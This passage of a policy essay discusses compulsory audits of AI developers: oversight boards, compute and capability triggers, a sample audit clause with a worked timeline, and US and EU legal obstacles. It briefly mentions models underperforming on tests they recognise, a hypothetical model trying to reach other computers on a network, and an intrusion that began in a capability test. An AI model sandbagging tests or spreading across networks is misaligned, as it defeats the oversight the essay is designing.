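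An AI board could do the same, and could also accredit public-interest groups and settle disputes over access. It would have to go further than the accounting board, under which companies still choose their own accountants. A company that wanted to weaken the board while appearing to cooperate could fill it with sympathetic experts. The June 2026 text of California's SB 813 had seven seats, two of them for AI businesses, one for civil society and one for workers. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have the expertise to set standards for every industry. A board could address this fair objection by appointing specialist panels. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that the signed version has the state's Government Operations Agency designate the verifiers.

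**Seats on audit teams** would suit groups that can't run an audit themselves. As a precedent, American rules on federally funded medical research require a review board to approve each study before it starts, and the board must include someone without a scientific background and someone with no tie to the institution. But the institution picks these people, and a meeting can go ahead without the unaffiliated member. An AI law should let the oversight board choose the group, require the group's presence and allow it to publish a dissent.

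A company may also try to use an organisation's reputation to gain credibility. Raji and colleagues recount that the face-recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate" across demographic groups, based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim didn't address the legal complaints about how Clearview had collected its photographs. A law could forbid companies from citing an organisation's participation as an endorsement.

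**Purchasing conditions** are easy to adopt because a government can decide what it buys. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal AI framework makes government purchases depend on safety requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises the blueprint because those requirements rely on test methods that don't exist yet. An agency could more easily ask a supplier to show whom it consulted during development and how it responded than apply such tests. Since an agency usually buys a finished product, this would mostly affect the supplier's next model. A company could also technically comply by consulting people only about the government edition.

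**Reduced liability** works as an incentive only if companies fear lawsuits. If a developer had admitted an auditor and answered its findings, a court could presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Full immunity would be too generous, because the company could stop worrying about harm. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft Great American AI Act describes protection for auditors instead, under which people harmed by a model couldn't sue the organisation that had audited it. This would attract more auditors, but some of them would be careless.

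The strongest combination seems to be auditors appointed under an oversight board and a duty on companies to answer. Government purchasing conditions and liability rules could support it, but a company that neither sells to the government nor fears the courts could ignore both.

### What should start the clock?

A compulsory audit needs a trigger, an event that starts the company's duties. Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company has to plan and pay for compute in advance, so it knows roughly how much a model will use before training starts. The EU already requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations, even if training isn't finished.

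SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have set an even earlier trigger by requiring safety protocols before training began, according to another analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Better training methods also let companies reach the same ability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. AB 1 lowers California's threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> (Mowshowitz 2026, *RTFB*).

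Compute is a particularly poor trigger for consultation on the harms that rights groups study, because even a small image tool can generate a fake nude from a teenager's photograph. For these harms, intended use would work better as the trigger. Developers planning an AI companion for children or a hiring tool would then have to consult civil-society groups, whatever the system's size.

A capability trigger starts the duties when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. This is closer to what people worry about, but the company decides when to run the test and how hard to try, so it has a reason to test late and with little effort. A model that recognises the test might also underperform. Capability results are better used to add scrutiny once an auditor is involved.

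Duties that address harms inside the company could naturally start at internal deployment, and AB 1 would require a risk assessment before that point. But if the law defined internal deployment as staff starting to use a model for their work, the duties would have come too late for the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a capability test. It would be safer to start them when any version of the model can first use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, including in a test.

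A fixed notice period is the simplest option. If a company must notify the regulator 90 days before release, everybody can plan around the date. But the company would not have to give notice of a model it never released, like the prototype that drove most of the Hugging Face intrusion. A company that releases an update every two months would also have to give notice of each update before releasing the previous one.

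Some bills set coverage by company instead of by model. AB 1 reserves its strictest duties for developers that spend more than $100 million a year on advanced AI research and development. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also ties coverage to research spending, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. An auditor could then visit such a company throughout the year without waiting for a particular model to trigger coverage. Companies might respond by moving spending to a subsidiary, which would probably be possible unless the legislature wrote the law to prevent it.

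The risks a law covers matter as much as its timing. PolicyRisk summarises the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A hiring model that unfairly rejected a million women would not meet that definition.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's existing law, describes a wider dilemma in which legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people unprotected. A regulator could reduce the risk of entrenching bad rules by reviewing the thresholds every year. SB 27, a second California bill introduced on 7 December, would help with such reviews by requiring developers to publish monthly, independently verifiable reports on how they use their computing resources.

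### A sample clause

The following clause combines several triggers. It is invented, as is the developer below.

1. A developer that plans to train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations must notify the oversight board 60 days before the main training run.
2. Within 20 days, the board appoints a technical auditor and a public-interest group. The developer must give the group a summary of the model's intended users, uses, data and safeguards, and the group has 30 days to comment.
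3. The auditor gets access no later than the day any version of the model can first use tools. It reports within 20 working days, but must tell the board about an urgent danger at once.
4. A different public-interest group gets the version intended for release 30 working days before launch, and reports within 20 working days.
5. The developer must answer each recommendation, with reasons, before it starts the main run, gives the model to its staff or launches it. The board publishes the recommendations and answers within a year, without trade secrets.

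A hypothetical company spends January to March on design, data and small trial runs. Its main training run lasts 120 days from 1 April and uses 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day, for a total of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The company gives the model tools on 2 August and makes it available to staff on 6 September. A test on 27 September shows that the model has dangerous hacking skills, and the company launches it on 15 December.

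| Possible trigger | Date it applies | What the company could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute above 10<sup>25</sup>, with 60 days' notice | 31 January | Almost everything |
| Actual compute reaches 10<sup>25</sup> | 20 April | Later training and safeguards |
| First use of tools | 2 August | Later training, safeguards and internal use |
| Staff begin using the model | 6 September | Safeguards and release plans |
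| Notice 90 days before release | 16 September | Safeguards and release plans |
| A test shows a dangerous capability | 27 September | Safeguards and release plans |
| Compute reaches 10<sup>26</sup> | Never | The company has no duty |

The calculation for the second row is 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (5 × 10<sup>23</sup>) = 20 days. This model turns out to be dangerous but would stay below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the Illinois audit law.

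Under the sample clause, the board appoints the auditor and the first group by 20 February, and the group comments by 22 March. Suppose the group is a children's charity and asks the company to drop a "best friend" mode for users under 18. In March the company would only have to change a planning document, whereas by November it might have trained and advertised the feature. The company has to answer before 1 April. If it refuses because it intends to check users' ages instead, the charity can quote that written promise.

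The auditor starts on 2 August and reports by 30 August, a week before staff get the model. In the first two weeks, the auditor might see the model trying to reach other computers on the network. It would have to tell the board immediately, since waiting until the 30 August report could be too late. Under this clause, the board can't stop the test, so the law also needs a public authority with an emergency power like the one in AB 1.

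On 3 November, a second group that has no advice of its own to defend gets the nearly finished product. It can test the age check by posing as a twelve-year-old. It reports by 1 December, two weeks before the launch, which leaves enough time to turn a feature off but probably not to retrain the model.

A company could comply with all this in form only. It might announce a plan for 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and later claim that it needed more, or answer every recommendation with "we have carefully considered this". The board could penalise implausible plans and send back answers that give no reasons. Continued training is harder to deal with, because a company that keeps extending one model never starts another main run. If the clause counted every further 10<sup>25</sup> operations as a new run, this company would need a new consultation every 20 days. Requiring one each time the total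 doubled would be more practical.

### Legal obstacles in the United States

**Trade secrets.** In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court decided that a trade secret can be property. If a government destroys its value by publishing it, the owner may be entitled to compensation for a "taking". But a company has a much weaker claim if it submitted the data in return for permission to sell its product, knowing that the government might disclose them. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists. An AI law is therefore safer if the auditor sees confidential material but publishes only conclusions.

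Physical access raises a separate problem. The closest case is *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which concerned a California regulation that let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking of the farms' property, but made exceptions for ordinary government safety inspections and for access that a business grants as a condition of a permit. An evaluator assigned by the state may well fit the first exception, but a campaign group with its own right to enter OpenAI's offices is much more like the union organisers. A legislature would therefore do better to give such groups documents and remote access.

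**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably couldn't make social networks report how they defined hate speech and disinformation, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A duty to answer could face the same objection. Courts are more tolerant of rules that make companies disclose plain facts about a product, such as "We did not collect the recordings." Making a company publish its opinion of whether its model treats women fairly would be legally riskier. The law could require the company to publish only what it did and to send its reasons to the board in confidence.

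**Inspections.** The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches. A few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, have less protection, but the Supreme Court has never added AI to the list. In 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles rule that let the police see hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to get a neutral decision-maker's review before being punished for refusing. An AI law should therefore give companies a hearing before it fines them for refusing access. A short deadline for the hearing, such as five days, would prevent a company from using it to keep an auditor out until launch.

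American courts are suspicious of laws that let private bodies regulate others. In 1936 the Supreme Court rejected a scheme that let some coal producers set binding terms for their competitors. In 2025 it upheld a federal telephone subsidy run with the help of a private company, because the government agency kept control of the decisions. State laws face their own constitutional rules. A law could probably let a civil-society group gather evidence and recommend a pause, as long as an agency makes the decision. If the group could block a model itself, the developer would have a strong case against the law.

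A federal oversight board would also have to be accountable to the government. In 2010, the Supreme Court allowed the accounting board to continue operating but struck down the rules that made its members unusually hard to remove. Legislators therefore can't give the job to independent experts and insulate them completely from presidential control.

**Federal pre-emption.** Congress can override state law, and the Great American AI Act draft would cancel state laws that specifically target the development of AI models for three years after it passed. Laws on how people use or deploy AI, and laws that apply to everyone, would stay in force. California could therefore probably still regulate a chatbot that children use, but could lose the power to make its developer consult anyone during training. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's sponsors, Jay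 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, want greater uniformity. Companies have reason to fear fifty different audit rules, but the draft's own audits check compliance and catastrophic risk, so pre-emption would remove state rules on consultation without replacing them.

Congress had not passed the draft by early December 2026, and states can try their own laws until Congress acts. Newsweek notes that the draft could conflict with California's new bills if it became law. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January unless legislators reintroduce it.

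### Legal obstacles in Europe

Requiring access raises fewer constitutional difficulties in the EU, because its law on trade secrets allows disclosures that other laws require. But companies have rights to property and to run a business, and any interference with those rights has to be proportionate, meaning it must serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. A rule that gave an environmental group a model's weights when it needed only energy records would probably fail that test.

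A 2025 judgment from the EU's top court suggests how judges might balance these interests. A woman in Austria had been refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the credit-scoring company couldn't rely on trade secrecy alone to refuse her an explanation. It had to give any information it claimed was secret to an authority or a court, which would decide how much she could see. An oversight board could make the same decision when a civil-society group asks for development records.

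Timing is a bigger problem in Europe because the AI Act generally doesn't cover research, testing and development before a company puts a product on the market. The Act is also meant to stop individual countries from adding their own restrictions on AI development. France or Germany probably couldn't adopt the sample clause alone, so campaigners would have to persuade the EU to amend the Act.

### Secure access

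Technology can reduce the conflict between access and secrecy. One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read. A test could work like this:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that will run the test.
2. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed digital fingerprint of it.
3. Both sides check the fingerprint. The company then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in its encrypted questions.
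4. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

AVERI used this kind of arrangement for its test of Gemini. The company could also deposit a fingerprint of each checkpoint with the oversight board. If a dispute arose later, the board could check whether the company had handed over the original checkpoint or a better-behaved one.

Secure access would strengthen a law in court, because a judge is more likely to accept an inspection that exposes very little. It doesn't help with a planning document that a rights group has to read, so the company and the group would still need a confidentiality agreement.

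Auditors can sometimes substitute one kind of access for another. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* calls this an "exchange rate" and suggests that an auditor who can't inspect a model's internals could ask for more data or computing power. A law could require a company that refuses one form of access to offer another that lets the auditor answer the same question. The paper also warns that people can copy a model's abilities or extract its training data with only ordinary access through a programming interface. Companies therefore take some risk with every customer, which weakens the argument that a vetted auditor is uniquely dangerous.

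### Patients and works councils

American AIDS activists are the best-known example of affected people changing a technical process before a product was finished. They protested at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 and at the National Institutes of Health in 1990 because drug trials were slow and excluded many patients. The sociologist Steven Epstein describes in *Impure Science* (1996) how they taught themselves enough biology and statistics to argue with the researchers. The activists won seats on the committees that planned government-funded AIDS trials.

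The activists changed how the trials worked. Researchers became more willing to include women and people who used drugs. They also became more willing to admit patients who were taking other medicines, which made the trials more like real treatment. A separate scheme gave promising drugs to people who couldn't join a trial. Activists didn't always agree. In 1994 one group infuriated other activists by asking the FDA not to rush the approval of a new AIDS drug, because the group wanted a larger trial first.

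The European Medicines Agency now consults patients when companies ask it for advice on planned trials. According to the agency's analysis of cases from 2017 to 2020, patients' input led to changes in roughly one development plan in five. This is encouraging for supporters of early consultation, although the agency was assessing its own programme. But a drug company has a strong reason to listen, because it can't sell a medicine without the regulator's approval, whereas an AI company that needs no approval can consult patients and then ignore their advice.

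German workplace law offers one model for such a duty. An employer that plans to introduce AI must inform the works council, which employees elect, early enough to discuss the plans. Since 2021 the law has treated an outside expert as necessary when the council has to assess AI, so the council doesn't have to prove that it needs one, and the employer generally pays. For software that can monitor staff, the employer also needs the council's agreement, and an arbitration panel settles disputes. These duties apply to the employer that uses the AI, not the company that trained it. Still, they give people without technical training an early say and an expert to explain the system.

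Patient groups also show that a role in decision-making can attract industry money. In 2017 a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* found that at least 83% of 104 large American patient groups received funding from drug, device or biotechnology companies. If a law gave public-interest groups a say over AI models but no budget for the work, AI companies would probably offer to pay.
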